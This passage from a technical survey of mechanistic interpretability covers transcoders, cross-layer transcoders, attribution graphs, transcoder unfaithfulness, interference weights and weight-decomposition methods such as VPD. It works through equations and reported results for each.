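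The comparison makes the latents look better than they are, because a single error term is a whole vector that can carry anything the SAE missed. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms for the residual stream, performance collapsed. The circuits they interpreted by hand were smaller, with 86 parts in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and both had a faithfulness of only 0.21. In these circuits, some latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural, and others carried that information past a clause such as "that the teacher sees". This is a plausible account of about a fifth of the models' performance on one kind of sentence. The score measures agreement on outputs, so even a score of 1 would not establish mechanistic faithfulness.

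### Transcoders

Another weakness of circuits of SAE latents is that the effect of one latent on another can change with the input. A latent before an MLP layer affects a latent after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a gradient that summarises the effect for one input may not describe it for the next.

Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by replacing the layer. Their transcoder looks like an SAE, but it takes in what the MLP takes in and learns to predict what the MLP puts out:

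fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + βᵢ)

MLP(h) ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Suppose latent i belongs to an early layer and latent j to a later one. Through the residual stream, i adds

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the input of j. The first factor depends on the text. The second, which researchers call a virtual weight, is the same for every text. If fᵢ is 3 and the virtual weight is 0.5, latent j receives 1.5 from latent i. On models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, interpretability and faithfulness to the output.

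A later variant, the skip transcoder, adds a linear map from the layer's input to its output, so the latents only have to account for the part of the output that the linear map misses. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that skip transcoders raised the model's loss less than SAEs or plain transcoders did and had more interpretable latents.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

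At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method to whole models. Ordinary transcoders handle each layer separately, so when several layers reinforce the same concept, the circuit contains a chain of near-duplicates. In one example, a path ran through seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP and every later one:

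a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) h(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the strengths of the latents that read it, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. The matrices E and D hold the reading and writing directions. Training minimizes the sum of the prediction errors across all layers and a sparsity penalty. The largest cross-layer transcoders had 10 million latents for an 18-layer test model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

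Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives a replacement model. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest predictions.

That is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues built a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They ran the original model, recorded where each attention head attended and how strongly each normalisation step rescaled its input, and fixed both at those values. They also added back the exact error in each predicted MLP output. These steps guarantee that the local model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

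With attention and normalisation fixed, one latent's effect on the input of another is linear, and the researchers can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the error terms and the likely outputs. The edge from node s to node t has the value

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the strength of s and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. A latent's input is the sum of its incoming edges, apart from any constant offset. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. People then label the remaining latents and group those that play similar roles.

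### Tracing a two-step answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. One was a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the other, which had two steps, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, and these combined with latents for "capital" to promote "Austin".

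Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before testing this account in the original model. When they set the Dallas group to a negative multiple of its usual strength, the Texas group weakened, the group that promotes names of capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals produced answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activated the California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

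Some of this agreement is automatic, because the intervention holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the direct effects within those layers have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's answer, which the procedure doesn't guarantee. The Sacramento result is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state, but it doesn't show that the graph contains everything else that helps produce the answer.

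Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. One reason is that the graphs don't explain attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later has "Aunt" again, the graph can trace the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it can't explain why the model attended to it. In July 2025 the Transformer Circuits Thread published a method for adding these explanations to the graphs. Error terms can also hide important parts of the computation. When a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled capitals and the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

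The latents can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Grouping latents by hand gets around this for a single prompt but makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. When they perturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but long chains of steps need to be tested separately. Other groups have since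 built similar graphs for open models and, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such tools, have reproduced many of the original findings.

### How a transcoder can memorise what the model computes

Anthropic's team had already warned that a transcoder might predict a layer's output by a different method than the layer itself uses. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) showed this happening in a constructed example. He wrote that researchers, himself included, had underestimated what changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what the activations contain, and an awkward description may be hard to use but not misleading. Because a transcoder describes a computation, it can be wrong about how the network gets its answer.

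The layer in Olah's example computes the absolute value of every input coordinate:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The correct mechanism is therefore known, and it has two parts per coordinate. In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned the correct parts almost exactly.

Olah then replaced some of the training inputs with copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When these copies made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that recognises p and writes out p:

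p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, this latent has a strength of 3 − 2 = 1 on p, so its output is exactly right. It is inactive whenever the first three coordinates add up to 2 or less, as they do on most other inputs. The three latents that should handle those coordinates had rotated so that they no longer activated on p. The transcoder needed one active latent for p instead of three, even though the layer itself processes p the same way as any other input.

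The difference affects the output for inputs other than the repeated point. At (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …), the layer returns 0.9 for each of the first three coordinates. If only the memorising latent is active there, the transcoder returns 2.7 − 2 = 0.7 for each.

This kind of error occurs only if a data point recurs in the transcoder's training data and training rewards sparsity. Olah varied both and found that their product determined whether a memorising latent formed. Real training text contains many repeated passages, but a language model may well have memorised some of them itself, and a latent for one of those passages would be faithful. Someone who finds such a latent still has to check whether the model memorised the passage.

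The remedy Olah tested uses the Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input. At p, raising the first coordinate of the input raises only the first coordinate of the layer's output. In the example with λ = 1, it raises all three coordinates of the memorising latent's output:

| Change in output per unit of input, at p | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁, original layer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
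| y₁, memorising latent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The full tables would take too much computation for a large model, so he compared their effects on random directions, which gives the same answer on average. The memorising latent disappeared, but the three ordinary latents remained slightly rotated.

A transcoder can game the penalty by learning latents that are barely active but have large weights, which changes its Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. Superposition also means that matching the Jacobian perfectly may be undesirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, activating it has small side effects on the Jacobian that don't need explaining. Olah called the work very preliminary, and it doesn't estimate how often real transcoders memorise, but it shows that a transcoder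 can predict accurately and have clearly labelled latents while using the wrong mechanism.

### Skipping the intermediate steps

One protection against such errors, Olah noted, is that a transcoder has to reproduce the model's state after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs would have to be nearly identical if their memory contents matched after every operation. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this protection, because a latent in the first layer can write the outputs of all later layers.

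*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small network with hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1. Its first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all sixteen input combinations reproduced every activation without using any latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A separate transcoder for each layer recovered the two steps.

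The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Once a latent is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty, which depends on the length of all the latent's output vectors concatenated. Four output vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of √4 = 2, while four separate latents with one such vector each would have a total length of 4.

There are signs of the same shortcut in language models. A longer account of the work, on LessWrong, describes cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 that often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. The two kinds also gave different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence. In the per-layer graph, general latents for lists of present-tense verbs helped produce the word "sell", and steering with them also worked on an invented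 licence. The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the cross-layer graph could still be right about most of it, but it lacks a latent that demonstrably affects the output.

One commenter said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that two different methods of multiplication agree on every pair of numbers. The commenter's standard is enough for predicting outputs, but someone who wants to know whether a model reasons through a problem or looks up the answer needs an explanation that also matches the model's method.

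Other replacements for MLP layers may be more faithful. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) replaced single latents with whole linear maps, a few of which are active on each token. This approximated layers much better than transcoders did at the same sparsity. Anthropic's team reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that a similar design was also more mechanistically faithful. The parts of this design transform activations but don't represent concepts, so researchers need an SAE or a similar method alongside them to find out what they act on.

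### Interference weights

The links between latents can be misleading even if every latent is right. An attribution graph explains one prompt, but a description of the whole model has to use virtual weights, which are the same for all prompts. These weights connect latents through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are latents, so the directions of unrelated latents can overlap. In the earlier example with three features in two dimensions, the directions for features 1 and 2 had a dot product of −0.5. A diagram of virtual weights would show a strong negative link between them, even if no computation in the network relates the two.

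In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss such weights, which do nothing useful or make the model slightly worse. They found that useful and interfering weights overlapped in size in small networks, so deleting the small ones doesn't solve the problem. They said Anthropic had designed attribution graphs largely to avoid this problem. Most latents are inactive on a single prompt, so most interfering links have no effect there.

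In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson measured the effect in a trained one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents, kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction, and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. This produced 331 million weights, over a hundred times as many as the original model has.

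They gave each weight two scores. Its *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's predicted probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to one output token, the score is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the strength of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives to the token. If s is always 1, a weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.0008. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, over a hundred times more. A weight's *helpfulness* is the average increase in the model's loss when someone removes it, so a harmful weight has a negative score.

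The weights from the token "IN" show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its effectiveness. The largest direct weight promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead puts the continuations "T" and "E" at the top, and "E" completes ACETYLCHOLINE. These direct weights connect tokens to outputs without any learned latents, so a poor dictionary cannot explain the mismatch between size and effectiveness.

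Large weights can be helpful. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights helpfully promoted pieces of Chinese characters. Across the whole model, however, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness separated them better. The most effective weights were all helpful, but those of middling effectiveness included both kinds.

Turner and colleagues then deleted the least effective weights. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 from 3.38, and removing 85%, which still left about 50 million, raised it by 0.07. In a random sample, 48% of weights were helpful on average, so a better score for choosing which to delete would probably not make the model much sparser. Far fewer weights may provide most of the total helpfulness. The researchers estimated that 2.4% of weights provide 90% of it, but they measured weights one at a time and couldn't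 tell what removing all the others together would do.

The result counts against the hope that a dictionary of latents and a filter for interference will together yield a short description of a whole network. It is weaker evidence that no such description exists. Turner and colleagues attributed the result to their choice of units and suggested, for instance, that grouping tokens by language or part of speech might make the same computation look simpler. *Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders* describes another approach, which trains latents to depend on only a few earlier ones. Its author calls the preliminary results moderately encouraging.

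### What a faithful circuit has to show

Matching the model's output is necessary but not sufficient for a circuit to be faithful, and error terms and fixed attention can make the match trivial. A circuit should reproduce the behaviour without these aids, or researchers should report how much of the behaviour the aids account for.

The circuit also has to predict the effects of changing the original model, including effects that the intervention method doesn't guarantee. These predictions should cover intermediate steps as well as the final answer. If a circuit has one step where the model may have two, researchers can block what the first layer passes to the second and check whether the behaviour persists. If a latent might have memorised a familiar passage, they can vary the passage slightly and compare the transcoder's output with the layer's. For claims about the model in general, they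 also have to show that the circuit's links affect the model's output on real text.

The Dallas circuit meets part of this standard. The Texas step passed a demanding test, but the graph treats attention as given and relies on error terms. Some researchers avoid the substitute layer by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons, as Arora, Wu and colleagues did in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Others decompose the model's weights, and later work compares this approach directly with transcoders. Virtual weights are also no easier to turn into permanent edits than linear features. Each is a product of several of the model's matrices, so deleting one in a diagram doesn't correspond to any single change in the original weights.

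## Decomposing the weights, 2025 to 2026

Transcoders can go wrong in these ways partly because they are a different kind of function from the layers they replace. A transcoder has many more hidden units than the layer, often with a different nonlinearity, so it can perform computations that the layer can't. To rule those out, researchers would have to know what form the layer's computation takes before designing the transcoder. Decomposing the weights avoids this problem. If a set of components adds up to a network's weights, the sum of any subset is another possible setting of those weights, with the same layers and nonlinearities. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the components as a new set of coordinates for the network's weights.

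There are infinitely many ways to write a list of weights as a sum, so the hard part is choosing one. Largely the same group of researchers published three methods for choosing between January 2025 and May 2026. All three aim for a short description of the mechanisms a network uses on each input. If a network has 10,000 components and 200 of them produce its output on some input, a researcher can name those 200, study them and ignore the rest. Naming one component out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so naming all 200 takes about 2,700 bits. The researcher also has to describe each component, so the components should be simple.

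### From copies of the network to rank-one pieces

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, splits a network's weights into components that each have a number for every weight. The method runs the network on an input and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network again, using only the sum of the k components with the highest estimates as its weights, and adjusts the components to make the second output match the first. Other loss terms push the components to add up to the original weights and push each component towards low rank, meaning that its matrices read from and write to only a few directions.

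The method found the known mechanisms in small artificial networks, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explained why it was impractical for larger ones. Each component takes up as much memory as the network, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would require 280 billion numbers. Users also have to choose k in advance, although nobody knows how many mechanisms a real network uses at once. The method worked only within a narrow range of settings. It also relies on gradients, which describe the effect of a tiny change, and removing a component altogether can have a very different effect.

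The stochastic method of June 2025 saves memory by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns contains 589,824 numbers, but one of these pieces needs only 1,536. When a piece acts on an activation h, the result is

(UVᵀ)h = (V · h)U

The piece measures how far h extends along V and outputs U multiplied by that amount. If V is (1, 0), U is (0, 2) and h is (3, 5), the piece measures 3 and outputs (0, 6).

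Linear features therefore reappear as parts of mechanisms, with V as a direction the network reads from and U as a direction it writes to. As Bushnaq had suggested, one piece can read "elephant" and another "furriness" from the same activation without double-counting. A matrix can also have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition.

The drawback of this saving is that researchers have to work out afterwards which subcomponents make up the same mechanism. Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so a mechanism that spans several layers, or needs more than one direction in a layer, is split across several subcomponents.

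### When a piece counts as important

The stochastic method also replaces gradients with ablations. A small neural network predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the piece has to stay fully on. If g is 0, removing all or part of it should leave the output unchanged. To test the prediction, the method multiplies each piece by a mask

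m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 always gives a mask of 1, and an importance of 0 allows any mask between 0 and 1. If g is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.6.

Training reduces the difference between the masked network's output and the original's. It also penalizes every importance value g above zero, so a piece keeps a high importance only if ablating it would substantially change the output. Researchers don't have to choose in advance how many pieces each input needs.

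Partial and separate ablations matter because parts can cancel. Suppose part A adds 1 to an output and part B subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that switched off all the supposedly unimportant parts together would accept that neither matters. Removing only A lowers the output by 1, and removing only B raises it by 1. With masks, their joint contribution is

m_A − m_B

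This is zero for every permitted choice of masks only if both importances are 1. Both parts therefore count as important, which is reasonable if the network actually computes the two values and then cancels them.

This verdict seems too harsh when A and B always act together. They may then belong to one larger mechanism, and removing that whole mechanism would change nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that testing rank-one pieces separately is somewhat stricter than testing whole components, and they don't know whether this causes serious problems in practice.

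Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the stochastic method on small networks with known mechanisms and reported that it found the right mechanisms every time. The attribution-based method had been unable to handle two of these networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* later applied the stochastic method to part of GPT-2, but nobody had yet decomposed a whole language model.

### Searching for the worst ablation

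Random ablations can miss serious flaws in a decomposition. Suppose a decomposition contains 100 pairs like A and B, all affecting the same output, and wrongly gives every part an importance of zero. With random masks, the errors from different pairs mostly cancel, typically leaving a total error of about 4. Keeping every A and removing every B produces an error of 100, but training on random masks alone would rarely include a combination like that.

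Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026, adds a search for such combinations. The search adjusts the values of r step by step in whichever direction makes the output worse, and training then changes the pieces and their importances to reduce the damage. Restarting the search for every batch of text would take too much compute, so during training the algorithm carries the values of r over from one batch to the next and updates them three times on each.

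An unlimited search would be too strict because of interference. If 10,000 idle pieces each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output, with random signs, together they typically shift it by about 1. A search could shift it by about 50 by keeping only the positive ones, but someone editing the model would be unlikely to choose that combination. To evaluate a finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same values of r for every text in a batch. Chance interference that adds up on one text should cancel on others, while a systematic flaw should cause errors on many of them.

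### The complete method

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where the remainder Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, so the sum is always exact. The remainder has an importance of zero by definition, which means that ablating it should also leave the output unchanged. Otherwise it could hide important computations.

A transformer predicts the importance of every piece at every position in the text. It uses activations from all layers and from both earlier and later positions. The later positions are useful because a piece may matter only for what the model does there.

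Training adjusts the pieces and the importance predictor together to reduce the sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalizes | Weight in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Difference from the original output under the worst ablations the search finds | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | Difference from the original output under random ablations | 0.5 |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all pieces | 0.0002 |
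| Frequency | Pieces that are important at many positions | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | The squared size of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The weights look lopsided because the terms have very different sizes. At the end of training, the importance term was 1,102 and the remainder term was 0.0000024. The reconstruction terms measure the difference in output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

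The exponent p in the importance term falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. When p is 2, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the term, which makes early training easier. When p is 0.4, the same importance adds about 0.4, so the term behaves more like a count of the pieces in use.

The frequency term deals with pieces that combine unrelated jobs. If one job reads V_A, another reads V_B, and both write along U, the two pieces add up to

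UV_Aᵀ + UV_Bᵀ = U(V_A + V_B)ᵀ

which is still a single rank-one piece. Suppose each job matters at 100 positions, and never at the same one. The importance term is the same whether there is one piece that matters at 200 positions or two that matter at 100 each. The frequency term multiplies the number of positions s by log₂(1 + s), so it comes to about 1,530 for the combined piece and 1,330 for the two separate ones. Training therefore favours separating them.

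Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial and error. They motivate it theoretically by arguing that a piece needs more precise numbers if more outputs depend on it, but they have no reason to think that rank and frequency are the best measures of simplicity. Rank can mislead, because a matrix that copies its input unchanged has the highest possible rank, though copying is about as simple as a computation can be. If the measure of simplicity is wrong, VPD could satisfy all its other requirements and still divide a network in the wrong places.

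### A language model in about 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on The Pile, a large public text dataset. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters, but not its token embeddings. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 remained live, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. That is fewer than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons.

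On average, 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of the live ones, had an importance above zero at each position. That is eight or nine per matrix, whereas a full description of any of these matrices could need 768. The second layer used about 19 subcomponents per position, and the last used about 92.

How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which ones stay on:

| Pieces switched on (without the remainder) | Cross-entropy loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
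|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last three rows matter most for the goal of a short description, because they leave out everything that VPD marks as idle or nearly idle. In these rows, the typical probability of the correct next token is 21% to 27% lower than in the original model. This loss is substantial, but training did not optimize these scores directly. Bushnaq and colleagues say that optimizing them would have made almost perfect scores easy to achieve, and that such scores would not have been evidence of faithfulness.

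They also compare these figures with the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for an SAE at one layer of GPT-4. VPD's result is more impressive in that it covers every layer, but the models differ enormously in size. The measure also depends on how efficiently each model used its training compute, so the comparison is only rough.

### How far the idle pieces can be ablated

The results of the adversarial search are much less favourable. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it on 128 texts of 512 tokens each, and the more steps it took, the more damage it found:

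| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that guessed uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, ablating pieces that VPD marks as unimportant therefore makes the model much worse than uniform guessing, because it assigns high probability to wrong tokens. Setting all of the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of 67.

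Some failure under adversarial search is acceptable because of interference. But Bushnaq and colleagues required the search to use the same values of r for all 128 texts, to stop it from exploiting chance interference on single texts. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole collapse to interference. They believe that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

The result means VPD has not met its central requirement for this model, that idle pieces can be ablated in any combination. It has met a weaker one, since the output survives random ablations and fairly short searches for damaging ones. That may be enough for someone who wants to remove a few pieces and run the model on ordinary text. The failure is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain the model on one input at a time and then combine the explanations. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether this decomposition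 is robust enough for that.

### The comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of the same model with sparse versions and measured the increase in loss. When they trained the transcoders in the usual way, to predict each layer's output, VPD increased the loss less at every level of sparsity they compared, whether they counted active pieces per matrix, active pieces per MLP layer or active parameters.

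The test favoured VPD because VPD is trained on the model's final output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also trained transcoders to match the final output, and VPD's clear advantage disappeared. With 16 active latents per layer, one set of transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

But those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for. When a transcoder replaces one layer, its errors change the input to the next. Researchers can let these errors build up through the model, or they can give each transcoder the input that its layer would have received in the original model. A replacement that computes what the layer computes should do about equally well either way. The increases in loss were:

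| Replacement | Tested on original inputs | Tested with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders trained with earlier errors had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which the original layers don't do. This is good evidence that a replacement can have a low loss and still be unfaithful, and that VPD is less prone to this fault. It doesn't show that VPD gives the shortest accurate description. Transcoders can do better if the only goal is a sparse replacement that works well under known conditions.

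VPD's pieces are about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders, and easier than those of transcoders trained on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by showing a language model several texts that activate a piece or latent and one that doesn't, and asking it to find the intruder. Both results hold only when importances below 0.1 are ignored, and counting them made VPD's scores much worse. Ignoring them seems fair, because pieces with such low importance contribute little to the model's performance.

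### Splitting, and agreement between runs

Feature splitting should be harder in a decomposition of the weights, as the 24-hour clock shows. Suppose someone tries to build the dictionary's 24 separate links out of weights. If R is the rotation that adds three hours and v₁ to v₂₄ are the directions of the hours, the piece Rv₃v₃ᵀ gives the right output at three o'clock, and there is a similar piece for every other hour. Each piece works alone, but with all 24 on, the output is 12 times too large, because neighbouring directions overlap and every piece adds to the output. The ablation test detects this error when it leaves several supposedly idle pieces on. The rotation needs only two rank-one pieces, both of which are always active.

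To test this in practice, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half the original number to four times as many. The number used stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from before), and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. Transcoders used almost all their available latents at every size.

The researchers also compared writing directions across dictionaries. Of the latents in a transcoder with 4,000 latents per layer, 57% had more than one close match in a transcoder with 32,000. Comparing the smallest and largest VPD runs gave a figure of 2.7%. This is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because VPD pieces from separate runs often have no close match. The steady number of live pieces is better evidence.

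The low agreement between runs is a separate problem. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD from different random starting points and paired each direction with its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions. It was only 0.28 for whole rank-one pieces. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 (0.61 for cross-layer ones), while transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.35 to 0.44.

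Some disagreement is harmless. The clock's rotation can be split into two rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and only their sum matters. Grouping pieces into larger components should restore the agreement, but the similarity between grouped components was still only 0.32. The grouping method may be at fault, since Bushnaq and colleagues had not tuned it carefully. They also suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, researchers could still use any one of them to explain the network but couldn't claim to have found a unique set of mechanisms. The result weakens one of the main arguments for VPD over SAEs, that VPD finds the network's own units.

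### Computations that span attention heads

The strongest results for VPD concern attention, which attribution graphs usually take as given. In each attention head, a query matrix turns the activation h at one position into a query, and a key matrix turns the activation h′ at another position into a key. The dot product of the query and the key determines how strongly the head attends from the first position to the second. Once both matrices are sums of rank-one pieces, this score is a sum over pairs of pieces, and each pair contributes

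(V_Q · h)(U_Q · U_K)(V_K · h′)

The outer factors measure whether each position contains what the pieces detect, and the middle factor measures how strongly the pieces interact. In this model, it also depends on the distance between the positions. A piece can write into several heads, so a single pair can influence attention in all of them.

One pair in the second layer directs attention to recent tokens. Both pieces are important at more than 96% of positions. The pair favours recent tokens in several heads, though a researcher studying one head at a time might have located the behaviour only in the head that attends most to the previous token. Removing the pair's query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. When Bushnaq and colleagues subtracted the pair's contribution from the attention scores, attention to recent tokens disappeared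 in every head that had shown much of it.

In a more specialised case, a query piece that responds to some forms of "to be" interacts with two key pieces. One responds to "it", and the other to words such as "there" or "it" that often come before the verb. Together, the query and key pieces detect phrases like "it is" and "there is". Such pieces are directions with readable meanings, as in the first goal, but here they explain why the model attends where it does.

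### Tracing and editing

Researchers can also trace how the pieces influence one another on a single prompt. In one example, the text contains an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", and the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest pieces that still gave the right answer with everything else switched off, and found a circuit of 14. Removing two of these pieces from the full model lowered the probability to 0.046, which shows that some of them matter. But the circuit failed completely when an adversarial search could switch other pieces partly back on.

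Circuits that can withstand such a search are much larger. The model also assigns a probability of 0.119 to a closing bracket directly after "u", and the robust circuit for that prediction has 162 pieces. A short circuit may identify the main steps and still omit most of what the prediction depends on. Even the larger graphs only record how strongly one piece influences another. They don't fully explain the model, because nobody can calculate its output from a graph alone.

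Since the pieces are parts of the weights, researchers can edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues chose an MLP piece that matters mainly at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its reading direction V but replaced its writing direction U with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o", while a colon in ordinary text kept its usual meaning.

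With 947 training examples, fine-tuning small adjustments to the same matrix raised the probability of "o" with fewer side effects than the manual edit. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects near emoticons but more in other text. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated pieces. The edit shows that researchers can use a decomposition to choose which weights to change and roughly predict the effect, but not that this is the best way to change a model.

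### Narrower targets and hidden duplicates

A rough count of the calculations suggests that decomposing the model with VPD took several times as much computing as training it. According to the published settings, the transformer that predicts importances has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study. Each new model also requires careful tuning of the importance penalty and two learning rates. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the largest demonstrations involve about 100 million parameters, while researchers have published SAE dictionaries for models ten to a thousand times larger.

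One response is to decompose only what a model uses for a particular task. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) does this by training on two streams of text. On the target texts, the rank-one pieces have to reproduce the model's output even when a search ablates the remainder of the weights. On ordinary text, the remainder stays fully on, so it can contain the mechanisms that the target texts don't need. Without the second stream, the pieces would be arbitrary in directions that never occur in the target texts, and removing them would have unpredictable effects on other text.

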